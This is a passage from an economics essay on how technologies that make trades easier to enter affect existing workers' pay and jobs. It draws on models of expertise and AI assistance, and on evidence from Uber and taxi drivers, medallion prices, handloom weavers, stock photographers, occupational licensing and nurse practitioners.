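Real skills don't form a single ladder. An aerospace engineer has more training than a hairdresser but can't cut hair. In the model, people whose expertise has become obsolete can only move down, but in reality some could move sideways into a job that uses their other skills. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose model includes retraining time, replace the ladder with separate estimates for each move between occupations, because a nurse can become a doctor far more easily than become a lawyer. When AI shortens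 retraining in their model, pay gaps between occupations still narrow, by about 9 per cent in the long run. The main idea therefore holds without the ladder, but newcomers would come mostly from similar occupations rather than from all lower-ranked ones.

They also add a possibility that Autor and Thompson's model leaves out. In that model, either a machine does a task or a person does, and the person needs as much expertise as ever. But an AI assistant can make a task easier while a person still does it, which could let people with less expertise do the job even if machines took over none of its tasks.

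The assumption that one worker must do the whole bundle is just as important. If employers could divide jobs freely, they would give the hard tasks to a few specialists and hire lower-paid workers for the rest, and occupations could open up without any new machine. Autor and Thompson don't model what holds a bundle together, but they suggest that handing work over takes time and explanation. For example, a professional who travels for work usually files her own expense claim because only she knows why she spent the money. That seems right for expense claims, but technology can also change how tasks are grouped. After automation, an employer might merge what remains of two jobs into one. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their model omits this regrouping.

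Autor and Thompson also assume that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1, so higher productivity never reduces the need for its workers. They concede in a footnote that the loss of accounting clerk jobs has another plausible explanation. Software may have made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer of them to keep all their books. In that case, jobs disappeared because employers needed only so much bookkeeping, rather than because few people could still do the work.

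The model gives this reading some support. In the model, removing the simple part of a job does not disqualify anyone who could already do the hard part, so employment in an occupation that still requires expertise stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have opened up. But the actual number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third. New and harder tasks, which the model leaves out, might have raised the barrier to entry, though weak demand could also have caused the fall.

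But weak demand alone should have lowered accounting clerks' pay, and their pay rose. Weak demand and rising pay would be compatible if employers kept their most skilled clerks and let the others go. The inventory clerks are stronger evidence, because their employment rose while their pay fell, which is hard to explain unless more people were able or willing to do the work.

Word rarity is a clever but rough measure of skill. Autor and Thompson point out that executives' duties are described in vague, common words such as "prepare plans", and among managers higher scores go with lower pay. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists but earn less than half as much. Old-fashioned words also distort the scores. Operating punch-card machines scores 11.3, more than reinstalling plumbing and wiring. Many of the tasks that vanished after 1977 involved obsolete equipment with unusual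 names, so the measure may record a loss of expertise where the work was never difficult.

In the model, entry depends on an occupation's hardest task, but the score in the data is an average over all its tasks. In the job with tasks at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, removing the easiest task raises the average from 0.5 to 0.65, although the same people can do the job as before.

Autor and Thompson have since checked the measure against a 2008 survey in which 1,295 workers described their duties in their own words. People who used more specialised language earned more. But among people in the same occupation with similar education and backgrounds, the link was about three quarters smaller and only marginally significant. The measure seems to distinguish between occupations much better than between people in the same occupation.

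### When workers can ask for help

In Autor and Thompson's model, someone who can't do the hardest task can't do the job, but in many workplaces that person would ask a colleague. In economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model, less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI to this kind of firm and find that who benefits depends on which of these roles the AI can fill.

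When AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain most, because it helps them solve hard problems without competing for their routine work. Experts gain less because AI competes with them as an adviser. Of the cases considered, this one comes closest to making an occupation easier to enter.

If AI can also work on its own and knows about as much as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine work. The least knowledgeable people then lose, while top experts gain because they can apply their knowledge through cheap AI workers. If such an AI knows as much as a solver, the least and most knowledgeable people both gain, and those who had only just qualified as solvers go back to routine work. A rule that restricted AI to giving advice would help the least knowledgeable people but reduce total output.

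This model, too, ranks everyone on one scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024), also by Ide and Talamàs, drops that assumption and considers an AI that knows more than people in one area and less in another. People and the AI then can't be ranked one above the other, and together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone.

The two approaches can disagree about the same job. Autor and Thompson expect AI that writes code to take over the most expert part of a junior programmer's work. That would lower starting pay but might bring in people who know what they want to build but lack the technical skill. Economists have begun to test this prediction for AI in general, using job advertisements. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI that works on its own at a junior level also hurts the least knowledgeable people, but it does the junior work itself, so people leave that work instead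 of entering it. Junior programmers' pay could fall under either account, so only the number of people doing the work could show which is right.

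## What happened to taxi drivers when ride-hailing apps arrived?

Taxi driving offers better evidence than most other trades on how easier entry affects the people already working in them. Uber reached American cities one at a time, so for several years researchers could compare cities that had ride-hailing with cities that did not. Because self-employed drivers file tax returns, researchers could also follow the same people from before the app arrived until well afterwards.

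### What used to keep people out

Taxi drivers once had to know the streets, find passengers and get a permit. Satellite navigation removed the need to know the streets. Ride-hailing apps took over finding passengers, which had depended on radio dispatchers, taxi ranks and a sense of where people would want a cab. The apps also avoided legal limits on taxi numbers, because those limits did not cover private cars that passengers booked by phone.

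In London, the main obstacle to driving a black cab is the skill that the Knowledge tests, and the city does not cap the number of cabs. In New York, yellow-cab drivers need far less training, and the main obstacle was the city's limit on medallions, the permits that every yellow cab must have and that owners can sell or rent out. Letting cars work without a medallion increases the supply of drivers much as easier entry does, but it doesn't make anyone's skill obsolete.

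Satellite navigation alone did not bring many new drivers into the trade. Drivers could buy navigation units years before Uber existed, yet the number of self-employed drivers in the American taxi and limousine industry rose only from 154,000 in 2008 to 209,000 in 2013. It then reached 683,000 in 2016 and 1.3 million in 2019, according to census figures in *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2025). The surge came when apps removed the other two obstacles, though the apps could hardly have used so many inexperienced drivers without navigation.

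The newcomers differed from the drivers who were already there. Between 2013 and 2016, the share of new drivers who were women rose from 15 to 25 per cent, and the share born in the United States rose from 31 to 58 per cent. By 2016, three quarters of new drivers also had income from a job with an employer. People who lost jobs in large layoffs also turned to driving, and were more likely to do so the longer Uber had been in their city.

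### Comparing cities with and without Uber

*Drivers of Disruption?*, a working paper by Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), was the first systematic attempt to measure how Uber's arrival affected taxi drivers. It uses a government survey of one in every hundred people to study the 50 largest American metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015. Its difference-in-differences estimates compare areas that Uber had reached with areas it had not.

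The table gives their basic estimates in log points, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Total hours worked | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Wage-employed drivers | +4.3 (8.2) | −10.0 (4.6) |
| Self-employed drivers | +35.2 (24.1) | +9.9 (11.3) |

When Berger and colleagues allowed each city its own trend, the estimated rise in self-employed work grew to 38.7 log points, or 47 per cent. The standard error was 32.5, so this result, often quoted as a rise of almost half in self-employed drivers, could easily be due to chance. So could the gain in self-employed drivers' hourly income. Only the pay loss among wage-employed drivers is clearly distinguishable from zero, and that also becomes uncertain when city trends are included.

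The published version, Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), reports that incumbent taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 per cent relative to those of drivers in cities without Uber, with no significant change in how much they worked. Berger and colleagues also compared taxi drivers with bus and truck drivers in the same cities, who faced the same local economy but no competition from Uber, and again found that taxi drivers' relative earnings had fallen.

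Cities usually set taxi fares, so competition could not easily lower them. Taxi drivers probably lost income because they spent more time waiting. In San Francisco, the average number of rides per taxi fell by 65 per cent between 2012 and 2014. Drivers who used a ride-hailing app had a passenger in the car for more of their working time, so their hourly income could rise while other drivers' fell.

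Abraham and colleagues doubt that the 10 per cent figure describes incumbents. It is based on wage-employed drivers, and in 2010 the industry had only about 42,000 of them, compared with 163,000 self-employed drivers. More than half of the wage-employed drivers in the occupation worked outside the taxi and limousine industry. Estimates for all drivers are also a problem because they combine incumbents with newcomers. In household surveys, people often misreport their earnings and employment status.

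### Following the same drivers

Abraham and colleagues instead used tax records to follow people who were self-employed drivers in both 2009 and 2010. They counted earnings as receipts minus expenses, including any rent on a cab. These incumbents declared an average of only $12,290 in 2011, partly because the tax rules allow generous deductions for mileage. Abraham and colleagues split them into two roughly equal groups, those who earned less than $12,000 in 2010 and those who earned more.

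In cities that did not cap taxi numbers, Uber raised the rate at which people took up driving in each of its early years by an amount equal to about 65 per cent of the national average rate. The next table shows the estimated effect on existing taxi drivers four years after Uber arrived. The earnings figures are in 2015 dollars and cover only those who were still driving.

| | No cap | Capped, except New York | New York |
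|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners' yearly chance of leaving (percentage points) | +6.6 | +4.4 | +1.4 |
| Low earners' annual earnings | −$636 | +$6 | +$915 |
| Higher earners' annual earnings | −$1,195 | −$412 | +$919 |
| Higher earners' annual earnings, relative to 2010 | −6.6% | −1.2% | +5.3% |

About 16 per cent of low earners left in a typical year, so an extra 6.6 points is a large increase. Many don't seem to have moved to other work, since low earners' chance of disappearing from employment records altogether rose by about 5 points. The tax records show that some people left traditional jobs, although Frey said of the earlier study, in the University of Oxford's *The Uber effect*, that "traditional jobs have not been displaced". Higher earners were no more likely to leave than before, but in cities without a cap they earned almost 7 per cent less than they otherwise would have.

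Average pay would make the effect on drivers look much worse. New drivers' average first-year net earnings from driving fell from $7,190 in 2011 to $2,110 in 2016, largely because more of them drove part-time alongside another job.

Annual earnings can also understate the loss if drivers work longer to make up for it. Abraham and colleagues had no data on hours, so they estimated miles driven from the expenses drivers claimed. In cities without a cap, incumbents drove about 80 miles a week more four years after Uber's arrival. For higher earners the increase was about 6 per cent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. If it is right, these drivers earned about 12 per cent less per mile, which is close to the hourly loss that Berger and colleagues found using a different method.

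The four-year figures are based on few places because Uber had entered only nine metropolitan areas by the middle of 2012. Abraham and colleagues also assumed that the effect grows by the same amount each year. When they relaxed that assumption, the estimated losses in cities without a cap hardly changed, but the estimated gains in New York grew.

### Why drivers lost less where taxis were capped

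Existing taxi drivers had smaller losses, or none, in cities that capped the number of taxis, even though entry rose slightly faster in those cities, excluding New York. Larger losses might have been expected there, because a cap keeps drivers scarce and ride-hailing apps suddenly made it less effective.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that demand may have grown more in large cities that restricted taxis. These cities historically had fewer taxis per resident, so the apps may have reached many people who had wanted a ride but could not get one. New drivers would then have served new passengers instead of taking existing ones from taxis.

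Another explanation, which Abraham and colleagues did not test, is that much of the scarcity premium never went to drivers. A driver without a medallion has to rent one from its owner, usually together with the cab. Suppose a driver takes $300 in a shift and pays $120 in rent. If the apps cut takings to $250 and the owner, struggling to find drivers, lowers the rent to $80, the driver's income falls only from $180 to $170, and the owner bears the other $40 of the $50 loss. Drivers could also switch to an app and stop paying rent.

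City size may also explain part of the difference between capped and uncapped cities. Most metropolitan areas with more than two million people capped the number of taxis, while few of those with under a million did.

New York needs its own explanation because its incumbent drivers appear to have gained. The city required app drivers to license their cars as commercial vehicles and to get a commission licence, which involved a 24-hour course, an exam, a drug test, fingerprinting and a medical. Entry rose more slowly than elsewhere, and in the more flexible estimates Uber had no effect on entry by the fourth year. Rules that slow newcomers down can evidently protect incumbents even after a cap has stopped working, though one city is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

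### What happened to medallion owners

The largest loss in New York was the fall in the price of medallions, which the tax records don't show. A driver who owned a medallion could report steady earnings while losing most of his savings.

The average price of an individual New York City taxi medallion was $872,000 in October 2014, according to a *New York Times* analysis reprinted in VI Consortium's *As Uber Continues To See Rapid Growth, Taxi Medallion Price Plummets* (2014). That was 17 per cent below its spring 2013 peak, which implies a peak of about $1.05 million. CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* gives a higher peak of $1.3 million and reports a sale at $241,000 in March 2017. By October 2026, medallions were selling for around $100,000, according to *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026).

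A medallion is worth what buyers expect it to earn in future, so its price can fall long before its income does. If income starts at R a year and buyers expect it to grow at a rate g forever, and if they want a return of r, then:

price = R / (r − g)

The collapse in medallion prices shows how much owners lost, but it is a poor guide to how much drivers' pay fell, because prices also depend on expected growth. A medallion that earns $52,500 a year is worth $1.05 million if buyers want an 8 per cent annual return and expect earnings to grow by 3 per cent a year. If they stop expecting growth, its value falls by 38 per cent to $656,000, even though it still earns as much as before. Buyers had good reason to expect growth. Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, has calculated that medallions gained roughly 10 per cent a year for 66 years (quoted in AutoMarketplace, 2025, *NYC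 Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*).

Drivers who had borrowed to buy a medallion could be ruined when it lost value. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* that at least eight New York drivers died by suicide in 2018 as medallion values fell.

New York has since limited the apps too. In 2018 it stopped issuing most new licences for app cars and other hired cars, and in 2019 it set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers. Both rules came after the period Abraham and colleagues studied, so they cannot explain why incumbents did well there. The number of licensed cars fell from 120,126 in August 2019 to 103,618 in February 2026, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026). The companies sometimes got round the pay rules by locking drivers out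 of the apps, and some drivers reported losing nearly half their income before the city tightened the rules in 2025.

Yellow-cab and app drivers now earn similar amounts. According to city figures that Khalifeh reports, yellow-cab drivers take home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax, and Uber and Lyft drivers take home roughly $43,000 to $54,000. Customers may not choose between them, since Uber passed more than 800,000 Manhattan ride requests to taxis in one recent month. Yet most yellow-cab drivers still rent their cabs, and owners absorb losses only when drivers have the stronger bargaining position. Weekly rental payments have risen by 32 per cent since 2022.

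### London's black cabs

London still requires black-cab drivers to pass the Knowledge, and only they may pick up passengers who hail them in the street. Drivers of private-hire cars, or minicabs, need a licence but don't have to pass the Knowledge, and they may take only passengers who book in advance. That rule protected cabbies well when booking meant telephoning an office and waiting. With an app, a passenger on the pavement can book a minicab in seconds and the driver can follow the phone's directions, so the law now protects cabbies' skill in a smaller part of the market.

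IBTimes UK's *15,000 Black Cabs, 105,000 Drivers* (2026) gives recent figures for London. Most of those drivers must be private-hire drivers, since there are seven drivers for every black cab. Even so, Transport for London reported in 2025 that applications for the Knowledge were growing. This suggests that applicants expect to earn more than minicab drivers, since qualifying takes three years, but the test is quicker to complete than it was in 2020, so applications could rise even if expected pay had fallen. Neither the driver numbers nor the applications show what happened to the pay of existing drivers. London is the clearer example of technology making a skill that takes years to learn less scarce, but the good earnings data come from American cities, where most drivers had much less training.

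### Is ChatGPT like Uber?

In remarks quoted in *Fortune* (Prakash, 2023), Frey said that "Uber didn't reduce the demand for taxi drivers" but did reduce what existing drivers could earn. He expected ChatGPT to increase competition and lower pay in the same way.

The taxi evidence supports the general pattern. A technology let in many newcomers, total work grew, and many incumbents earned less without losing their jobs. The evidence also suggests that Frey's version is too mild in one respect, because the lowest-paid incumbents often left. But the 10 per cent figure can't be applied to other occupations, because it combines the effect of lowering the skill required with the effects of making passengers easier to find and letting drivers avoid permits. ChatGPT, by contrast, doesn't remove the need for a law licence. Pay could also fall further in occupations where a scarce skill accounts for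 more of incumbents' pay than it did for American taxi drivers.

Drivers also have to be where their passengers are, so their pay in Chicago can fall only to what people there are willing to accept. By contrast, a newcomer in Manila could use AI to edit a Chicago firm's reports, and might find a much lower rate attractive. Abraham and colleagues caution that the effects could be very different when work is remote and workers compete nationally or internationally.

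Demand for rides grew a lot, which limited the fall in taxi drivers' pay. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that Uber's basic service alone was worth $6.8 billion more to American customers in 2015 than they paid for it. Some kinds of skilled work may have as much unmet demand, particularly where high prices have kept people from buying it. But lower accounting fees won't lead a company to file more than the one set of accounts it must file each year.

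The comparison with ChatGPT is weakest on what customers can do for themselves. Uber made it easier to hire a driver, but it didn't help passengers drive themselves. ChatGPT can help a newcomer sell translations, and it can also let clients translate documents without hiring anyone. In the earlier example, where only entry became easier, supply rose by 30 log points and pay fell by 15 log points, or 14 per cent. If clients also did 20 log points of the work themselves, pay would fall by 25 log points, or 22 per cent, and the number of jobs would rise by 5 log points instead of 15.

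## What happened to handloom weavers and photographers?

Ride-hailing apps brought in new drivers but did not automate driving. In British cotton weaving, newcomers arrived first and a machine followed a generation later, so it is possible to estimate roughly how much each reduced existing weavers' earnings. Photography went through the same two stages. Digital cameras and online agencies let amateurs sell pictures from about 2000, and AI image generators began to replace some photographs about twenty years later.

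### The weavers' boom

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Machines transformed spinning first. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours in 1780 and 300 by about 1795. People still wove the yarn by hand, mostly at home, so cheap yarn greatly increased demand for weavers. William Radcliffe, a weaver who became a manufacturer, recalled in a memoir excerpted in the Modern History Sourcebook that people knocked windows into the walls of barns and cart-houses to make room for looms. Some muslin weavers of the 1790s wore top boots and ruffled shirts when they delivered their cloth.

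Weavers earned this high pay because demand had grown faster than their numbers, not because their skill was rare. Weaving had always been easy to enter, since most people could learn plain weaving quickly and a loom cost little. The spinning machines gave people a reason to become weavers but did not make weaving any easier, so this is not strictly a case of technology making a trade easier to enter. It still shows what happens to pay when many newcomers join a trade.

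In 1835, a parliamentary committee published the earnings in the table. These figures are for the worst-paid work, but Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, thought they applied to much of the trade. The food column assumes that a weaver divided the money equally between flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. A shilling (s) was twelve pence (d).

| Period | Weekly earnings | Food this bought | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
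|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 281 lb | 164,000 (1801) | very few |
| 1804–11 | 20s | 238 lb | 184,000 (1806) | very few |
| 1811–18 | 14s 7d | 131 lb | 212,000 (1813) | 2,400 (1813) |
| 1818–25 | 8s 9d | 108 lb | 240,000 (1820) | 14,150 (1820) |
| 1825–32 | 6s 4d | 83 lb | 240,000 (1831) | 55,500 (1829) |
| 1832–34 | 5s 6d | 83 lb | 213,000 (1833) | 100,000 (1833) |

There were only 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788. After 1833 their numbers fell to 135,000 in 1839 and 40,000 in 1850, while the number of power looms in one factory inspector's district more than doubled between 1835 and 1845. A separate series that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910 gives very similar average earnings of 20s in 1806, 8s 3d in 1820 and 6s 3d in 1830.

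Weekly earnings understate the fall in hourly pay because, by some accounts, weavers worked four days a week in the good years and six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s. Experienced weavers' pay fell too, so the decline was not just an effect of low-paid beginners pulling down the average, a problem that complicates the taxi figures. Merchants paid by the piece, and the rate for weaving 24 yards of cambric, a fine cloth, fell from 31s 6d in 1800 to 22s in 1810 and 12s in 1820, a total drop of 62 per cent.

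### How much of the fall came before the power loom?

By 1811–18, handloom weavers' weekly earnings had fallen by 45 per cent, when the weavers still vastly outnumbered power looms. That was 57 per cent of the whole fall up to 1834 measured in shillings, but only 38 per cent measured in log points. By either measure, a large part of the loss came before power looms could have been the main cause. Measured by how much food the earnings could buy, about three quarters of the loss came that early, but food was expensive during the wars with France, which hurt other workers too.

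The next few years are harder to interpret because power looms were spreading while earnings fell by another 40 per cent between 1811–18 and 1818–25. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an estimate that power looms were hardly faster than handlooms in the first decade of the century and up to seven and a half times as fast by the mid-1820s. If their relative speed in 1820 was between those two figures, power looms then made up between 6 and 31 per cent of Britain's capacity to weave cotton. The lower end seems more likely because John Kennedy, quoted by Chapman, wrote in 1819 that it was still doubtful whether the labour saved was worth the cost of the machinery.

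### Too many weavers, or the power loom?

Historians disagree about whether an oversupply of labour or the power loom did more damage to handloom weavers. Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), emphasises oversupply in a trade that almost anyone could enter. Robert Allen's 2018 article on the weavers gives the power loom the central role, as do Acemoglu and Johnson, who use much of the same data.

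The power loom does not explain the early wage losses well, or the losses on fine cloth before the 1830s. Power looms began to produce the most delicate muslins only in that decade, long after the rate for cambric had collapsed. Even in 1834 they were not much use for Bolton's cloth, and 7,000 to 8,000 people there still wove by hand, while 733 worked on power looms. Yet the rate for one Bolton cloth had dropped from 29s in 1797 to 5s 6d.

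In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, the threat of the machine can hold pay down, but only if employers would gain by switching to it. Before about 1820, it was far from clear that they would. In the 1820s, weavers who had lost plain work to the power loom may also have crowded into finer work and lowered its price. Neither effect explains why the cambric rate fell by 30 per cent between 1800 and 1810.

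In Wood's series, handloom weavers' pay fell by another quarter after 1820, and an oversupply of weavers is a poor explanation. There were no more handloom weavers in 1831 than in 1820, while imports of raw cotton, a rough guide to demand for cloth, rose by 85 per cent between 1821 and 1831. Without a machine to do the extra weaving, pay should have recovered.

Oversupply also doesn't easily explain why pay seems to have fallen below what newcomers could earn elsewhere. English farm labourers earned about 22d a day in the 1820s, or 11s for a full week, while the average handloom weaver's pay had already fallen to 8s 3d a week by 1820. The comparison is rough, because many weavers were women and children who could not have earned a farm labourer's wage, and farm work was not always available. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, adds that Irish immigrants competed for weaving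 work in the west of Scotland. Many weavers would also accept less money to stay at home and set their own hours.

Longer hours made the oversupply worse. A weaver with a family to feed might respond to a lower rate by weaving more cloth, which makes the elasticity of labour supply negative, whereas the earlier examples of easier entry assumed that lower pay drives people out of an occupation. If that elasticity is −0.5 and the elasticity of demand is 1, a rise of 30 log points in the supply of labour cuts the rate by 60 log points, or 45 per cent, instead of the 15 log points in the earlier example. Some taxi drivers seem to have responded to Uber similarly, by driving more.

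Newcomers and longer hours probably caused most of the fall in weavers' pay before about 1815. The power loom then kept pay from recovering and eventually eliminated the occupation. War, bad harvests and heavy taxes also hurt the weavers, but Chapman points out that other workers suffered less from them, and that the weavers' position got worse after peace came in 1815.

### Photographers

Photographers once had to know how to expose film correctly without seeing the result. Those who developed their own film also had to buy darkroom equipment and learn to use it. A digital camera shows the picture at once, so a beginner can learn by trial and error at almost no cost. In the edition of *Photographers* based on 2006 data, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that digital technology was reducing barriers to entry.

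Selling pictures became easier too. A stock photograph is an existing picture that an agency licenses to anyone who wants to use it. Traditional agencies asked photographers to apply with a large portfolio, and before 2000 professionals and very serious amateurs supplied most of the pictures, according to Selling Stock's *Are Photographers Leaving The Stock Business?*. Then microstock websites such as iStockphoto and Shutterstock opened the market to everyone. Deccan Herald's *For photographers image shrinking path* describes a woman named Pruitt who uploaded holiday photos taken with a $99 camera and got a contract with Getty Images, a leading agency. Her cheques sometimes paid for a family dinner and sometimes almost covered a mortgage payment.

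Prices for stock pictures fell steeply, but only trade sources record them. *Stock Photography's Historic Earnings Decline For Creators* (Pickerell, 2020) explains that in 1989 the price of a picture depended on how the customer meant to use it. O'Reilly's *Microstock Library Links*, the appendix to a guide for contributors, later listed iStockphoto's prices as $1 to $15 a picture, of which the photographer got 20 cents to $3 at the basic commission of 20 per cent. Shutterstock paid 25 cents a download until a contributor had earned $500, which took 2,000 downloads, and 30 cents after that. At 30 cents, it would have taken 500 downloads to replace the $150 a photographer had once made from a single licence. Selling Stock's *Leading Photographers Say Microstock Revenue Falling* reports that income declined even among the top microstock contributors.

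Lower prices did bring in new customers. Selling Stock's *Stock Photography* describes a large group of buyers who could not afford traditional stock pictures, and in 2006 Getty paid $50 million for iStockphoto, whose revenue the year before was probably about $6 million. But new demand helps photographers less than it helps drivers, because a thousand extra customers can all license the same picture without creating more work for photographers.

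The supply of photographs also doesn't shrink when photographers quit, whereas weavers who left the trade stopped making cloth. Selling Stock's *Decline In Return-Per-Image* points out that when amateurs lose interest, their pictures keep competing with those of people trying to make a living. Prices can therefore stay low long after newcomers stop arriving.

### What official statistics show

Official figures show no collapse in jobs or pay for American photographers. They held 122,000 jobs in 2006, 139,500 in 2010 and 145,000 in 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Photographers*, the median photographer with an employer earned $44,660 in 2025, up 71 per cent from $26,170 in 2006. Consumer prices rose slightly less.

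Pay gaps among employed photographers narrowed. A photographer at the 90th percentile earned 3.6 times as much as one at the 10th in 2006 and 3.0 times as much in 2025. This wage compression came from fast growth at the bottom rather than a fall at the top, so it is weak evidence that newcomers were eroding the pay of the best photographers.

The pay figures exclude the self-employed, who are the photographers most likely to have lost money. They made up 67 per cent of photographers in 2025 and probably include most of those who sell stock pictures. The job count does include them, but an amateur who starts a small business adds as much to it as a full-time professional does. The number of jobs could easily rise while the incomes of established freelances fall.

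The share of surveyed news photographers working full-time fell from 74 per cent in 2015 to 59 per cent in 2018, according to the University of Stirling's *Global survey of news photographers reveals financial challenges* (2018). The survey may not have reached the same people each time, and newspapers were cutting staff for other reasons.

### Why weddings are different from stock pictures

An amateur who takes one excellent picture in a thousand can sell it as stock, but a wedding photographer has to take good pictures reliably because the ceremony can't be repeated. Stock customers also see the picture before they pay, so they hardly need to know who took it. A couple has to choose a photographer before any pictures exist, which makes reputation and past work valuable.

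A failed shoot for a large advertising commission can waste the money spent on models, a location and a crew, so saving a little on the photographer may be a bad bargain. Digital cameras also didn't teach newcomers how to put a nervous person at ease or plan a complicated shoot. A wedding needs a photographer there in person, so a couple in Ohio can't use the millions of pictures that amateurs elsewhere have uploaded.

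How much this protected fees is uncertain, because official statistics don't separate weddings or top commissions from other work. The closest figure is for employees in photographic services, the industry that includes portrait studios. Their median pay also rose by about 71 per cent between 2006 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects people to keep wanting new portraits and companies to keep hiring commercial photographers, but it also expects AI-generated images to replace some stock photographs.

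### Learning, demand and buyers

Weavers' pay varied greatly with how hard their work was to learn. Government commissioners who studied the trade around 1840 found that weavers whose work took both strength and skill, or unusual skill, earned 20 to 28 shillings a week. The worst-paid weavers, whose work needed neither, could earn as little as five or six. Part of that difference came from the power loom, which took over plain cloth first. But Chapman finds that coarse weavers were already in distress around 1790, when fine weavers were prospering, and he attributes this partly to how quickly coarse weaving could be learned.

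Growing demand protected weavers only while it outpaced the supply of labour. Raw cotton imports more than quadrupled between 1781 and 1791, then rose by 68 per cent in the next decade and 40 per cent in the decade after. People kept joining the trade after its best years had passed, and many could not leave it. Some could not afford the 20 shillings it cost to refit a loom for other cloth, almost four weeks' earnings by the early 1830s. Early power-loom factories mostly hired women and children, and in 1820 they employed only about 11,000 people.

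Buyers who can judge quality do not always favour established workers. Power looms made more even cloth than hand weavers could, and customers liked it so much that dishonest manufacturers stamped handwoven cloth "power-loom". A professional's photograph may be better but not worth the extra money. Adweek's *Amateurs Are Killing Photography Just Like They Killed Everything Else* mentions a colleague who looks through amateur stock sites but turns to Getty's professional division when he needs something good. He can evidently tell the difference, but the cheaper picture may still be good enough for many of his purposes.

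## Does the quality of work fall when newcomers enter?

Buyers of cloth and stock photographs could look at the goods before paying. A patient often can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one even afterwards, and a firm that hires a programmer may not find the faults in the code for months. If newcomers do worse work and buyers can't see the difference, easier entry could hurt buyers as well as established workers.

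### The case for a minimum standard

George Akerlof described the problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad used cars. Sellers know whether their car is good, but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale then gets worse, so buyers lower their offers further.

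The same thing can happen to services. Suppose a careful bookkeeper's work is worth $100 a day to a client and a careless one's is worth $40. Careful bookkeepers could earn $80 in another job, and careless ones $20. If 80 per cent of bookkeepers are careful and clients can't tell them apart, clients pay $88 and everyone stays. Now suppose new software lets careless newcomers enter until only half of all bookkeepers are careful. Clients offer $70, the careful bookkeepers leave for their $80 jobs, and the price drops to $40. Careful bookkeepers leave once their share falls below two thirds, but their pay starts to fall well before that, even though their work is as good as before.

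Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that a minimum standard can rescue such a market. An exam that kept careless bookkeepers out would bring the price back to $100. The case for a standard is strongest where customers care a lot about quality and good work costs little more than bad. Midwifery may be an example. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, cite two studies of the early twentieth century which found that the first licensing of midwives reduced deaths among mothers and babies.

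But the exam also eliminates the $40 service, which some clients would have wanted. Leland thought that a profession allowed to set its own standard was more likely to set it too high than too low, and members do gain when fewer people qualify. In a presentation for Wisconsin's legislature, Nunn noted that requests for licensing usually come from practitioners rather than consumers. A high standard may raise the quality of the work that gets done while leaving more people with no worker at all, when they could otherwise have hired a less trained one.

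### Nurse practitioners and doctors

Nurse practitioners are nurses with a graduate degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. American doctors train for about twice as long and earn about twice as much. As of 2021, about half of the states still did not let nurse practitioners work fully independently. Changes in law rather than technology gave them that right elsewhere, but this is still the closest test of what happens when people with less training take over experts' tasks. It also involves many people. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) reports that the training of doctors' substitutes has grown far faster than the supply of doctors.

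*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) examines how pay, prices and safety changed when states relaxed their rules on nurse practitioners. Nurse practitioners earned more where they had more independence, and doctors earned less. The paper estimates from insurance claims that strict rules raise the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child by 3 to 16 per cent. It finds no evidence that the rules affected quality or safety.

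Relaxing the rules brings care to people who had none only if there are enough nurses to provide it. *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that after states expanded what nurse practitioners were allowed to do, employers wanted more of them and their earnings rose. Employment grew only slightly because higher pay did little to increase the supply of nurse practitioners, and this largely prevented any gain in access to primary care.

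Chan and Chen reached a less favourable result on quality. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the American armed forces, let nurse practitioners work without supervision from December 2016. Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 of its emergency departments over the next three years. A simple comparison with doctors makes the nurses look better than they were, because the departments sent them healthier patients. Chan and Chen therefore compared days when more nurse practitioners were on duty, and a patient was more likely to see one, with days when fewer were. Departments set their rotas months ahead, and patients who came on days with more nurse practitioners were no sicker or healthier than others who came to the same department at similar times, so the number on duty when a patient arrived was close to random.

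| | Nurse practitioners' patients | Doctors' patients | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of visit | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 11% longer |
| Cost of visit | $813 | $978 | 7% higher |
| Preventable hospital stay within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.25 percentage points higher |

A preventable stay is one that good earlier care could often have avoided. The increase is 20 per cent of the average rate, or one extra stay for every 400 visits. Chan and Chen found no clear effect on deaths, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small increase or decrease.

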